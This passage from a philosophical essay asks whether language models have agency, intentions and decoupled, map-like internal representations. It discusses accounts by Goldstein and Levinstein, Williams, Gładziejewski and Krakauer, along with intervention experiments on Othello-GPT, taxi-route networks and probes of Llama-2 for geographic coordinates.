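Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues as evidence that models might form plans. The models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. ChatGPT-3 made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it settled for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest an ability to use game theory. This is weak evidence, because a player who simply wants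 the most money and already knows the rules has no obvious reason to change strategy after trying the other role. The earlier round may just have changed the text that the model was continuing.

That would be an instance of instability, which they consider potentially the most serious problem. Small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as different means to one goal. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all of the behaviour. The second reply is easy to abuse, since almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please someone. Its defenders need to predict what the model would do when telling the truth would displease the user.

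Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger evidence in agents that write and test software, because these agents break a goal into parts and revise the plan when a step fails. They still leave the question open, partly because users set the goals and each session starts without memories of the last. Neither reason seems decisive, since employees act on goals that others give them and people with severe amnesia still act. Goldstein and Levinstein's third reason is better. Training, developers' instructions and users' requests may leave a model with competing tendencies and no coherent set of desires.

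Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise their 2025 argument, language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The argument is appealing because it starts from something everyone can observe, such as a chatbot answering when someone asks for the quickest way to Shibuya. But people also say that a telephone recording answers their questions about opening hours, and in that sense answering doesn't require desires. If "answering" is instead defined so that it does require them, whether chatbots answer is the point in dispute.

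### Intentions inside the network

Williams, who proposed the Warsaw example, looks for intentions more directly. In an interview for AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, he explains why they matter to speech. On a traditional view, asserting something requires an intention to make the hearer believe it, so producing the right words isn't enough. He then describes five features typical of human intentions:

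- Directive function. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the fridge. An intention to put beer there should change the fridge to fit it.
- Distality. People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact movement, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job leaves almost everything open.
- Commitment. An intention settles conflicts between desires and normally persists unless there is good reason to reconsider it.
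- Planning. An intention to go on holiday leads to further intentions, such as buying a ticket, and rules out others that conflict with it.

Williams doesn't offer these features as a definition, and he suspects that the question of whether language models have intentions may have no clean yes or no answer, because a state could have some of the features and lack others. One candidate he examines is the function vector, an internal pattern that researchers propose to explain how a model picks up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model that has picked up the task continues with "down". If an internal pattern carries the task of giving opposites and so changes what the model writes, it has something like a directive function. The task is also fairly abstract, since it doesn't specify a particular word.

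Evidence of commitment is harder to find. While the examples remain in the text, the model can infer the task again at every step, which would look like persistence even though the model was not keeping to an earlier decision. A better test would introduce both good and bad reasons to drop the task partway through, and check whether the model drops it only for the good ones.

Naming a state from its role inside the network also raises a general worry. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that calls an internal state an intention if it does what intentions are ordinarily supposed to do, and argues that "ecological worries" undermine the method in standard cases. For example, a pattern that behaves like an intention in a word game might do something else in a long conversation about trains.

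If researchers found intentions in a language model, they could apply the everyday sense of action to it without circularity, provided that their evidence for the intentions was independent of the map the model was supposed to use. With base models, it is also unclear whose intentions these would be. A base model that continues a general's memoirs may represent what the general wants, and this may shape the text much as the general's own desires would have. If the same model is given a pacifist's letters to continue, it will write text that serves the opposite aims.

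Butlin's standard looks the most useful of these for assessing action guidance. It connects an output with what the output achieves, and an accurate map is supposed to improve that connection. It also doesn't require a model to maintain itself or answer for its conduct. In the comparison below, Keshet explicitly rejects agency for language models, as do Barandiaran and Almendros. Most of the other verdicts come from applying a standard to cases that its proponents may judge differently.

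| Standard | Base model | Post-trained chat model | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sense: desires or intentions | Doubtful. It may represent a writer's aims, but these change with the text. | Open. Some internal patterns direct its output, but commitment is uncertain. | Open, with a stronger case. A plan can shape many later steps. |
| Technical sense: reducing prediction error by changing the world (Gładziejewski) | No. Sampling doesn't compare outcomes or correct an error. | Not shown. Users' replies return as input, but writing need not aim to make a prediction true. | Partly. It can change things and correct its course, but not to keep itself intact. |
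| Sensitivity to instrumental value (Butlin) | No. In training, its predictions never affect the text that follows. | Probably, if rewards for whole answers shaped it. | Probably, and more clearly if it drops steps that stop helping. |
| Degrees of agency (Dung) | Very low. It pursues little beyond the next token. | Low to moderate. It can keep to a task during a conversation. | Higher. It can pursue a goal over many steps. |
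| Self-maintaining autonomy (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No. Its activity doesn't produce or maintain it. | No. Training on ratings gives it other people's norms. | No. Tools extend its reach, but others build it and set its goals. |
| Owned commitments (Keshet) | No. It doesn't take its outputs as its own. | No. It can write "I promise" without being committed. | No. Carrying out a plan doesn't make the plan its own. |
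| Answers as acts (Cappelen and Dever) | Doubtful. It may follow a question with more questions. | Yes. It answers questions and makes suggestions. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Stable dispositions to act (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Doubtful. Its apparent goals vary with the text it continues. | Open. Its behaviour may be too sensitive to wording. | Open, with a stronger case. It revises plans, but its goals may be a patchwork. |

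## What decoupled use requires, and decoupled from what

A structure can guide action while its user is in constant contact with whatever it represents. Decoupled use requires that the structure also be usable when that thing is absent, or at least isn't controlling what the user does. This is hard for an animal, which spends most of its life dealing with things in front of it. A language model is never in contact with Tokyo, so the city's absence adds no difficulty when the model gives directions there. Whether models meet the condition depends on what their use of a structure must be decoupled from.

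### Standing in for what is absent

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 1991 that representations let a system coordinate its behaviour with things it can't always sense. A moth can steer by the light of the lamp it is flying towards, but a navigator heading for a port beyond the horizon needs something on board to stand in for the port. Gładziejewski borrows Haugeland's wording to say that representations can do their job even when their object is not "reliably present and manifest".

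In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio described two kinds of problem that seem to need representation, and called them "representation-hungry". One kind concerns things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as what to do if the last train has gone. The other concerns things that are present but share no simple physical feature. A burglar has to treat a small painting and a laptop alike, although nothing in the light they reflect marks both as valuable. Only the first kind calls for decoupled use. *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features* (Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout, 2022) summarises Clark and Toribio's view as a continuum, from processes that arise from direct coupling with the surroundings to processes that run independently of any outside stimulus.

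Rick Grush proposed a mechanism in 1997, and developed it with Clark two years later. Feedback from a moving arm takes time to reach the brain, so someone who relied on it to reach for a cup would always be correcting an out-of-date position. Grush suggested that the brain contains an emulator, an inner model that receives a copy of each command to the muscles and predicts the feedback before it arrives. In a later version of the theory, the brain corrects these predictions by Kalman filtering, an engineering method for combining predictions with noisy measurements. In its simplest form, the correction is

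new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the measurement is more reliable. Suppose the emulator predicts that the hand is 40 centimetres from the cup and the eyes report 30. In good light K might be 0.9, which gives an estimate of 31 centimetres. In near darkness it might be 0.2, which gives 38. When K is 0, the measurement has no effect and the emulator runs on its predictions alone. Grush thought that people use emulators in this way to imagine and plan, so the model that controls a movement can also rehearse one that never happens. Clark and Grush took such detachable stand-ins to be the mark of genuine representation.

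### Partial and complete decoupling

Gładziejewski distinguishes two levels of decoupling. A driver who follows satellite navigation through an unfamiliar city uses a map in a partly decoupled way. The map determines where the driver turns and shows junctions that are still out of sight, but the driver also watches the road and will soon correct the plan if a street is closed. Someone who studies a map of Tokyo in a European flat uses it in a completely decoupled way, because nothing they see there can correct their plan. They can still use the map to prepare for a trip, whether or not they ever go.

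Gładziejewski makes a similar distinction with toy cars, adapting an example that Ramsey took from Robert Cummins. A car has to drive through an S-shaped track. Inside the car is a groove of the same shape, and a rudder moving along the groove turns the steering wheel. Neither the groove nor the steering wheel has any causal contact with the track. This is enough for what Gładziejewski calls weak decouplability, although the car as a whole is on the track throughout. Strong decouplability requires that the structure can guide action while the whole system has no causal connection with the track. In his example, a car contains a miniature car and a miniature track. Before setting off, the full-size car tries out differently shaped grooves on the miniature and then uses the one that worked best.

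Weak decouplability is his minimum for any representational mechanism, and it is easy to meet. The car with one groove never compares two courses of action and would crash on any other track. The car with the miniature tries things out on a stand-in, and the result changes how it later drives. This is much closer to what people do with a map of a distant city.

When Gładziejewski applied the distinction to predictive coding, he was confident only about partial decoupling. For example, a brain predicts how a tiger's fur will feel before the hand touches it, and the touch soon confirms or corrects the prediction. He called complete decoupling more speculative, because predictive coding was a theory of perception and action, and it was unclear how far it extended to thoughts about the past, the distant future or the merely possible. He had two reasons for optimism. Brain areas for perception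 and movement are also active when people imagine things, perhaps because the brain's model is running a simulation. Some theorists had also used predictive coding to explain dreaming, proposing that the brain runs its model without correction from the senses and removes unneeded parts.

The evidence about imagining has since improved. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings by Wadia and colleagues from single neurons in the human ventral temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A substantial share of the neurons tuned to objects had the same tuning whether people saw the objects or imagined them. So the brain reuses a perceptual code when the object is absent. The recordings don't establish the speculative part of Gładziejewski's proposal, which is that the code belongs to a model that works by reducing prediction error.

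### How much contact is allowed

Real animals usually represent things while in direct contact with them, which is a problem for any strict version of the condition. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* ("Madness Rather Than Method"), Miłkowski (2017) reviews a book in which Gładziejewski defends a version of his account. Miłkowski finds one of the book's conditions too strong, namely that whatever uses the representation must adapt to the represented object without interacting with it directly.

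Miłkowski imagines adding bumpers to a toy car that already steers by an inner map, as a backup in case the map fails. The car's steering now responds to the walls as well. Under the strict condition, which rules out direct interaction, the map would stop representing the track even though the map hasn't changed. Organisms have many such backups and routinely combine several sources of information, so Miłkowski proposes a weaker condition that allows direct interaction as long as it isn't necessary.

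The amendment seems right, and Gładziejewski's English article already contains half of it. His definition of decouplability there requires only that a structure *can* work without contact, but his definition of the component that uses the structure still rules contact out.

Miłkowski also doubts that there is a clear line between online and offline use. When someone imagines a hippopotamus they saw yesterday, the causal chain began with light bouncing off the animal, so one could say that the hippopotamus is still acting on them. He doesn't find this very convincing, but he complains that Gładziejewski never says where a direct interaction ends. He also raises the case of Pierre, who mistakes a white umbrella for a sunshade. There is no sunshade for Pierre to interact with, so his thought about one would have to be offline, and so would every other misperception.

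Gładziejewski answers the puzzle about Pierre by distinguishing the object a system is actually dealing with from the object that would make its action succeed. Pierre is dealing with the umbrella, so his use of the representation is online, and it is mistaken because only a sunshade would suit what he intends to do. The hippopotamus case is harder because any cut-off between past and present contact will be somewhat arbitrary.

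Rutar and colleagues treat decoupling as a matter of degree, so they don't need a cut-off. They distinguish it from detachment, by which they mean representing something that is neither present nor recently encountered. A decoupled representation can be about an object in plain view, as long as the object has only a weak causal influence on it. The retina is low on their scale because incoming light largely determines its activity, though even its cells subtract a prediction based on what their neighbours receive. The primary visual cortex is in the middle and can become active without visual input. The prefrontal cortex depends only a little on outside stimulation. The brain can also adjust the degree of decoupling by changing how much weight it gives to prediction errors, much as K does in the emulator. Rutar and colleagues think that successful behaviour depends on regulating decoupling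 well, and that poor regulation contributes to hallucinations under psychedelic drugs.

They claim only that some features of representations are a matter of degree, not that being a representation is. The approach is still useful for language models, because it lets us ask how much something other than the current input shapes a structure's activity, instead of looking for total independence from that input.

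### Offline control without representation

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher who prefers to explain behaviour without representations, argues that a system can control its behaviour offline without representing anything. The mallow *Lavatera cretica* is a possible example. Its leaves follow the sun during the day and turn back overnight to face the coming sunrise, and they can keep this up for a few days without sunlight. The plant is preparing for a sunrise that has not yet happened, but few people would say that it is thinking about it.

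Gładziejewski replies, as he does about keys, that all four conditions have to hold together. The reply works if the mechanism behind the offline control has no structure that resembles anything. It is less convincing for the mallow, which presumably relies on an internal clock. The phases of such a clock occur in the same order as the phases of the day, and the plant benefits from the match. The clock also runs in the dark, and light resets it when it drifts, so it comes close to meeting all four conditions. Gładziejewski could accept that the clock represents the time of day, or he could argue that resetting a clock isn't the same as detecting an error. The first answer would not satisfy Chemero, and the second would make Gładziejewski's reply depend heavily on the condition about error.

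For language models, Chemero's point means that internal activity preparing for a later word isn't automatically a representation of that word. It might be a disposition that unfolds over time, like the turning of the leaves. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the network uses the content of the activity.

### Representation as deliberate thought

John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, sets a much higher standard. In an abstract for a debate, he describes representation as what must be present for "overt deliberative thought", such as contemplating black holes or inventing Narnia. He thinks most intelligent behaviour doesn't require it, as when an arctic fox survives on the ice without thinking about what ice is.

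In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), a podcast discussion hosted by Paul Middlebrooks, Krakauer calls representation "a conscious, overt moment of use". He therefore counts a memory that nobody is recalling only as stored information that the brain can turn into a representation. He compares it to a closed laptop, which he says contains no Word document until someone opens it. The philosopher Rosa Cao disagrees, arguing that information stored in a standard format, ready for retrieval, is already much closer to a representation than unstructured information is. Edouard Machery, another philosopher, points out that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris even if nobody ever used it again. Krakauer accepts this for finished maps on paper, but says that if someone interrupts him while he is drawing directions to a café,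 the undrawn half is no longer in his head in map-like form.

His reason is that neuroscientists often say neurons "represent" a stimulus when they mean only that the two are correlated, which he thinks makes it look as if they have begun to explain thought when they haven't. In the commentary *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer calls the acceptance of such loose usage a sad fate for an important concept.

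The distinction between storage and use applies well to language models. What a network has learned about Tokyo stays in its weights while nobody is running it, like the map in the garden. Activity vectors exist only when the network processes text, so evidence of decoupled *use* has to come from the activity, even if the relevant knowledge is in the weights.

Krakauer's emphasis on consciousness is harder to apply to language models. He allows that some representations are unconscious, but warns that "implicit policies", meaning learned ways of responding, explain much of what people attribute to unconscious representations. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, go further and say that unconscious planning with a model of the world probably doesn't exist. If they are right about brains, that is a reason for caution about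 language models, since most of the models' admirers don't claim they are conscious. The experiments are still worth doing, because researchers can inspect and alter a network's activity far more thoroughly than a brain's.

### Decoupled from Tokyo

Suppose a language model in a data centre in Oregon tells a user to take the Ginza Line from Ueno to Shibuya. If an inner structure guides the answer, that structure satisfies even Gładziejewski's strong definition of decoupled use, because the whole system has no causal connection to Tokyo while it answers.

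A lookup table in Oregon would do so too. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner explain that language models aren't machines of this kind, because they can memorise only a limited amount of text word for word and they produce text that isn't in their training data. A rough calculation also suggests that Block's machine would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a table that covers only routes between Tokyo stations is easy to build. If decoupled use required only that Tokyo be absent, this table would meet the condition as fully as any language model.

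If indirect contact counts, as in the example of the hippopotamus, the lookup table is not decoupled, but neither is any printed map, including the one in the European flat. Much of a model's training text about Tokyo goes back to people who had been there, so a causal chain connects the city to the model. Similar chains connect the city to the table and to every printed map. If none of these chains count as contact, the table is decoupled.

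Researchers can learn about an animal by comparing what it does when the thing it is dealing with is present and when it is absent. In the standard biological example, a rat's hippocampal place cells can fire for places where the rat is not, while it rests or decides which way to go. A text predictor has no comparable contact with Tokyo that researchers could remove. The comparison makes more sense for models that act through tools, because they have contact with some of the things they deal with.

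### Decoupled from the prompt

A text predictor does have contact with text, so its prompt is a better counterpart to an animal's surroundings. Independence from the prompt is much harder to achieve than independence from Tokyo, because the text so far and the fixed weights determine all of the network's activity. The program that runs the model usually stores some results from earlier positions to save time, but it could delete them and recompute them from the text with essentially the same output. So the network has no state that persists independently of the text. It is also inactive between replies, whereas a brain stays active during sleep.

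*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* bases an argument on this dependence. It begins with Descartes, who thought that a machine might utter words when something acted on it but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, the paper separates two abilities that people show in conversation. Productivity is the ability to form an unlimited number of new sentences from a limited set of elements. Creativity, in the special sense meant here, is the ability to use language in ways that suit the situation but that no identifiable stimulus controls.

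The paper argues that language models are productive but not creative. A model always produces output when it receives an input and never without one, so the paper concludes that its outputs are "strictly fixed to external stimulation". The paper applies this to tool-using agents too, because their actions still trace back to a user's request or to other data they receive. It also holds that the originality of an output makes no difference. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to the paper, the disproof was still a function of the model's local environment.

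This establishes that something outside the model has to start it, but not that the prompt fixes what happens next. The paper itself recalls Chomsky's complaint that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained what people say by stimuli he could identify only after they had said it. Naming the prompt as the stimulus has a related weakness. An observer can predict from the prompt that the model will write something, but a statement of Erdős's conjecture doesn't tell anyone how to disprove it. Most of what made that output a disproof came from the model's weights and from the long process that the prompt started.

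In an extreme case, a program can start a base model with only a marker for the beginning of a text, and the model might then write a page about Tokyo's railways that no one asked for. Even in an ordinary conversation, most of the input soon comes from the model itself. When it produces the two-hundredth token of its answer to a ten-token question, its input contains ten tokens from the user and 199 of its own.

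A question about Ueno can send the reader in the European flat to a map and determine which part of it they look at. Their use of the map is still decoupled, because the question doesn't contain the layout of the city. A defender of the paper could correctly reply that the text and the weights together still determine every probability, but for a language model too, the important thing is whether the prompt supplies the content that guides the answer.

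That still isn't enough to separate a language model from a lookup table. The user's question starts a search of the table, but it doesn't contain the stored reply either. The difference has to come from what the system then does with the content.

### Decoupled from the next word

Rutar and colleagues contrast decoupled representations with causal mediators, which are just stages in the processing of a stimulus. Every forward pass of a language model ends with probabilities for only the next token, so a sceptic could regard all the activity in that pass as merely stages between the latest text and that token. If the sceptic were right, the model would contain mediators and no decoupled representations.

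Suppose the model has written "From Ueno, you should" and the next word is "take". Its activity at this point may only make "take" likely, or it may also carry information about the Ginza Line, which the model will name two words later, or about a change of trains that it won't mention until the next sentence. The transformer's design allows this, but only experiments can show whether models do it.

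A representation can also be decoupled from the next word and still be only about text. A model writing rhyming verse might select "light" as a rhyme well before it reaches the end of the line. Its representation of that rhyme would be decoupled from the word it is now producing, but might carry information about the word "light" and not about light itself.

When a model reasons in writing, its own words become part of its input. Once it has written "the statue is in Shibuya", every later forward pass receives the name "Shibuya", so a later reference to Shibuya is no evidence that the network is supplying the name from within, even if the user's question never mentioned it. Claims about decoupled use in written reasoning should therefore say whether "input" means what the user wrote or all the text so far.

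### A working test

Absence of Tokyo is too easy a requirement for text predictors, and independence from all text is impossible. The test applied to the experiments below is a stipulation that lies between these extremes, and it doesn't come from Gładziejewski or his critics. A structure in a text predictor passes if:

1. it carries content that is neither in the input nor the immediate output, where the input is all the text so far and the immediate output is the next token;
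2. the network operates on this content, for instance by combining it with other information or comparing it with an alternative;
3. the result affects the model's later behaviour, meaning what it writes or does after the structure has formed.

A user might ask, "I'm at Ueno and want to see the statue of the dog Hachikō. Which line should I take?" The statue stands outside Shibuya Station, and a good one-word answer is "Ginza". "Shibuya" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model could still reach the answer by working out that the statue is in Shibuya and then finding a line that goes there from Ueno. If it had instead learned a direct association between "Ueno", "Hachikō" and "Ginza", it would give the same answer but fail the test for decoupled use.

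Researchers could tell these apart by finding the activity that seems to carry "Shibuya" and replacing it with activity for Roppongi, a district that the Hibiya Line connects with Ueno. If the network is combining the destination with stored information about the lines, the answer should change to "Hibiya". The replacement should also have the right effect on answers to other questions, such as how long the journey takes. A probe that reads "Shibuya" from the activity would support only the first part of the test.

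Some cases will be borderline because the text so far can determine a piece of content without stating it. In the Manhattan network, for example, a list of turns determines the taxi's current position, which the network uses to choose the next turn. But each new turn updates that position, so this is partial decoupling at most, like the dot that marks a driver's position on a satellite navigation screen. Activity about an intersection the taxi has not reached would be a stronger case if the network used it to choose between two routes.

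The test covers only decoupled use, so a structure could pass it without being map-like. The pattern for "Shibuya" might work as a simple label, even if its relations to the patterns for other stations don't mirror the layout of the city. Evidence for structural resemblance has to come from elsewhere.

Several of these authors would reject the test or want to change it. Krakauer would probably find it too weak, because a network could pass without anything resembling conscious deliberation. Chemero could accept that a model had passed but deny that this made the structure a representation. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* implies that no such result could show that a model is free of its stimuli, since a prompt still has to start the process. Rutar and colleagues would presumably prefer a measure of degree to a pass or fail. Gładziejewski might find the test too strict, because the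 toy car meets his minimum standard although it only follows its single groove and never compares it with another. But if it were enough for the city to be absent, a printed table of Tokyo routes would also meet that standard, so a test for text predictors has to require more.

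## Intervention experiments: whether internal structures steer the output

An internal structure can guide action, or be used offline, only if the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the structure and observing the output. Board games suit these experiments because their rules determine exactly which outputs should follow from a change, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

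### A board in a network trained on moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose black has a disc on C6, white has one on D6, and E6 is empty. Black can play E6 and turn D6 black. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colour of each disc, which can be worked out from a list of past moves but isn't recorded in it.

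Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc, and it received no information about the rules or about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in the random-game version and 5.17 percent of the time in the championship version. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed from the random training set every game that opened at C5, about a quarter of all possible games.

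They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises the worry that such a powerful probe might have computed the board state itself. The same kind of probe got more than 25 percent of squares wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended partly on Othello-GPT's training. But only an intervention could show that Othello-GPT used the board state.

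The researchers picked one square and adjusted the network's activations at the latest move until the probe classified that square differently. If D6 changes from white to black, for example, black should no longer be able to play E6, unless another line makes the move legal. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit, even though such boards could not have appeared in training.

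The researchers got the best results by repeating the edit over five layers. Editing a single layer was less effective because the next layer partly restored the original board from activity they hadn't changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the activity to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build up the board while others are already using it. The board is therefore not a single object that can be found and replaced at one layer.

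Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network. Its activity marks discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and not as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about up to 99.6 percent of squares, while one for black, white and empty never did better than about 75 percent. To flip a square, they only had to add a vector:

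new activity = old activity + α × (direction for "mine" on that square),

where α sets the strength of the push. After this edit the network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, brought the errors down to 0.02. A linear probe has little capacity to work out a board from a list of moves, so this result removes most of the worry about the nonlinear probes.

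The case also shows that probing results depend heavily on the labels researchers choose. Researchers who tried only linear probes for black and white would have found no good linear code. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* cites the case as a reason to worry that researchers project their own categories onto a network.

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises replications, including one that found a linear representation of the board in a network with a single layer and a single attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found very similar board features across them. This makes it less likely that the board was a quirk of one network, though similar features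 don't by themselves show that the models use them. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in networks trained on more than one variant of the game. Directions found with classic Othello could also steer the board in another variant, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar, so comparing geometry alone would have underestimated how much the two variants shared.

### Many local rules, one coherent board

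The edits don't show how the network works out the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because a game can last 60 moves and a forward pass has only eight layers.

Millière and Buckner report that Othello-GPT seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate local rules that sometimes conflict. For example, when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one unit pushes the network's activity towards counting B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This is often right, because such a move often traps the discs in between, but later layers have to correct it when it is wrong. The rule doesn't carry over to similar lines elsewhere on the board. The 2024 research behind this finding could not rule out that the network also has a compact general method.

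The network can also find legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough. But edits to the board representation still worked in endgames, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside the shortcut.

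The structures that steer a model's output may not represent a coherent board, and predicting legal moves one at a time is a poor test of whether they do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column a probability of one in seven will be right about which moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions, without tracking anything.

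They therefore test longer continuations. If two openings lead to the same position, a network that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two openings lead to different positions, the network should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other, which they call distinction. The Othello-GPT trained on championship games did badly on both measures, while the one trained on random games did well and kept producing almost entirely legal games when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it.

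Millière and Buckner cite the local rules and Vafa's results together as signs that Othello-GPT lacks a single, globally consistent way of representing the board. But the two findings concern different networks. The local rules come from the network trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues also edited and which did well on Vafa's measures. That network seems to combine many local rules into an accurate board. The rules indicate where it might go wrong, but relying on them doesn't make the board incoherent.

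### Streets and a compass

Vafa's networks trained on street routes look worse on the same measures. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time, but scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression. The one trained on random walks scored 0.50 on compression, although it was almost perfect on distinction.

Beckmann and colleagues, who found an accurate map inside the random-walk network, explain its compression score differently. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, the network's activity identified the correct intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, when the test continuation led the taxi into long rides of a kind rare in training and the signal for its position weakened. When the researchers reinforced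 the signal after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. An intervention that improves performance is better evidence that the network uses a signal than one that worsens performance, because almost any large disturbance does damage.

Swapping one intersection's pattern for another could not show whether the network uses relations between places, but another of their experiments comes closer. They injected the pattern for an intersection, supplied a move such as "north", and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6 percent of the streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. So the network's processing links the patterns for neighbouring intersections much as the streets link the intersections themselves. This link lies in how the activity changes after a move.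 Similarity between the patterns is a less reliable guide to the map, because it depends more on whether intersections have the same legal exits than on how close together they are.

The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a ring of patterns that encode the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of about 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

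The network trained on exact shortest routes also had a compass, but its map was much poorer. Swapping in an intersection's pattern worked more than half the time for only 14.9 percent of its intersections, compared with 94 percent in the random-walk network. So it seems to have been good at finding short routes with a compass and not much of a map. A language model could give correct directions from Ueno to Shibuya for a similar reason.

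### What editing a board can't settle

Each edit to Othello-GPT's internal board changes the next move it predicts. The model's input is a list of moves, which doesn't include the fact that D6 is white but does determine it, and the model updates its board with every new move. The board is therefore at most partly decoupled from the input, like the taxi's position in the Manhattan network.

Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board representation to play out possible continuations, so the representation may only serve as input to a learned policy for choosing the next move. This is unsurprising for the version trained on random games, since looking for a winning line would not help it predict random moves. It might help a chess network trained to choose good moves.

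Editing Othello-GPT's internal board representation also does not make its moves actions, because its outputs, like a base model's, had no instrumental value in Butlin's sense during training. The edits change the output precisely and predictably, but recalibrating a weather station's barometer does the same to the station's output, which is not an action.

### Maps of the world in ordinary language models

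Researchers have no set of rules for checking every output of a language model trained on ordinary text, so they have often started with facts that are easy to check, such as the locations of places.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave base Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity at the end of its name. On held-out names, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. A similar probe predicted when historical figures died with an R² of 0.84, but the R² for locations within New York City was only 0.36.

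Gurnee and Tegmark also describe how such a probe could mislead. If the activity recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn to give every place the coordinates of the middle of its country. This would produce a plausible world map even though the model had none. To check for this, they left out whole countries when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predictions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this share rose from 7 percent to 16 percent when the place's country was left out, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right position relative to others but not in the right absolute position.

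Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models had learned spatial features, and concede that a hierarchy of regional categories could also explain it. The concession is needed because even vectors built only from word counts carry some information about a place's location. They also identified individual units whose activity tracked place or time, and used simple interventions to check that the models relied on these units.

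Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the map as a whole. They trained coordinate probes on two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then changed the activity for a city's name so that the probe's reading moved towards or away from the city's true coordinates (35.7° north and 139.7° east for Tokyo). They then tested how well the model could name the city's country. Williams reports that moving the activity away from the true coordinates harmed performance considerably, while moving it towards them improved performance only slightly, though both effects were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were already performing close to their best.

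The small improvement is more informative than the large loss, for the same reason as with the repairs to the Manhattan network. But the models' task was to name a country, and moving the activity towards Tokyo's coordinates may strengthen whatever marks the city as Japanese. That would make "Japan" more likely even if the model never uses coordinates. Asking whether Tokyo lies east of Osaka would be a better test, because both cities are in Japan and a country label wouldn't help. If a model used coordinates to answer that question, it would be a promising case of decoupled use, because neither the question nor the answer contains them.

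### One vector for many capitals

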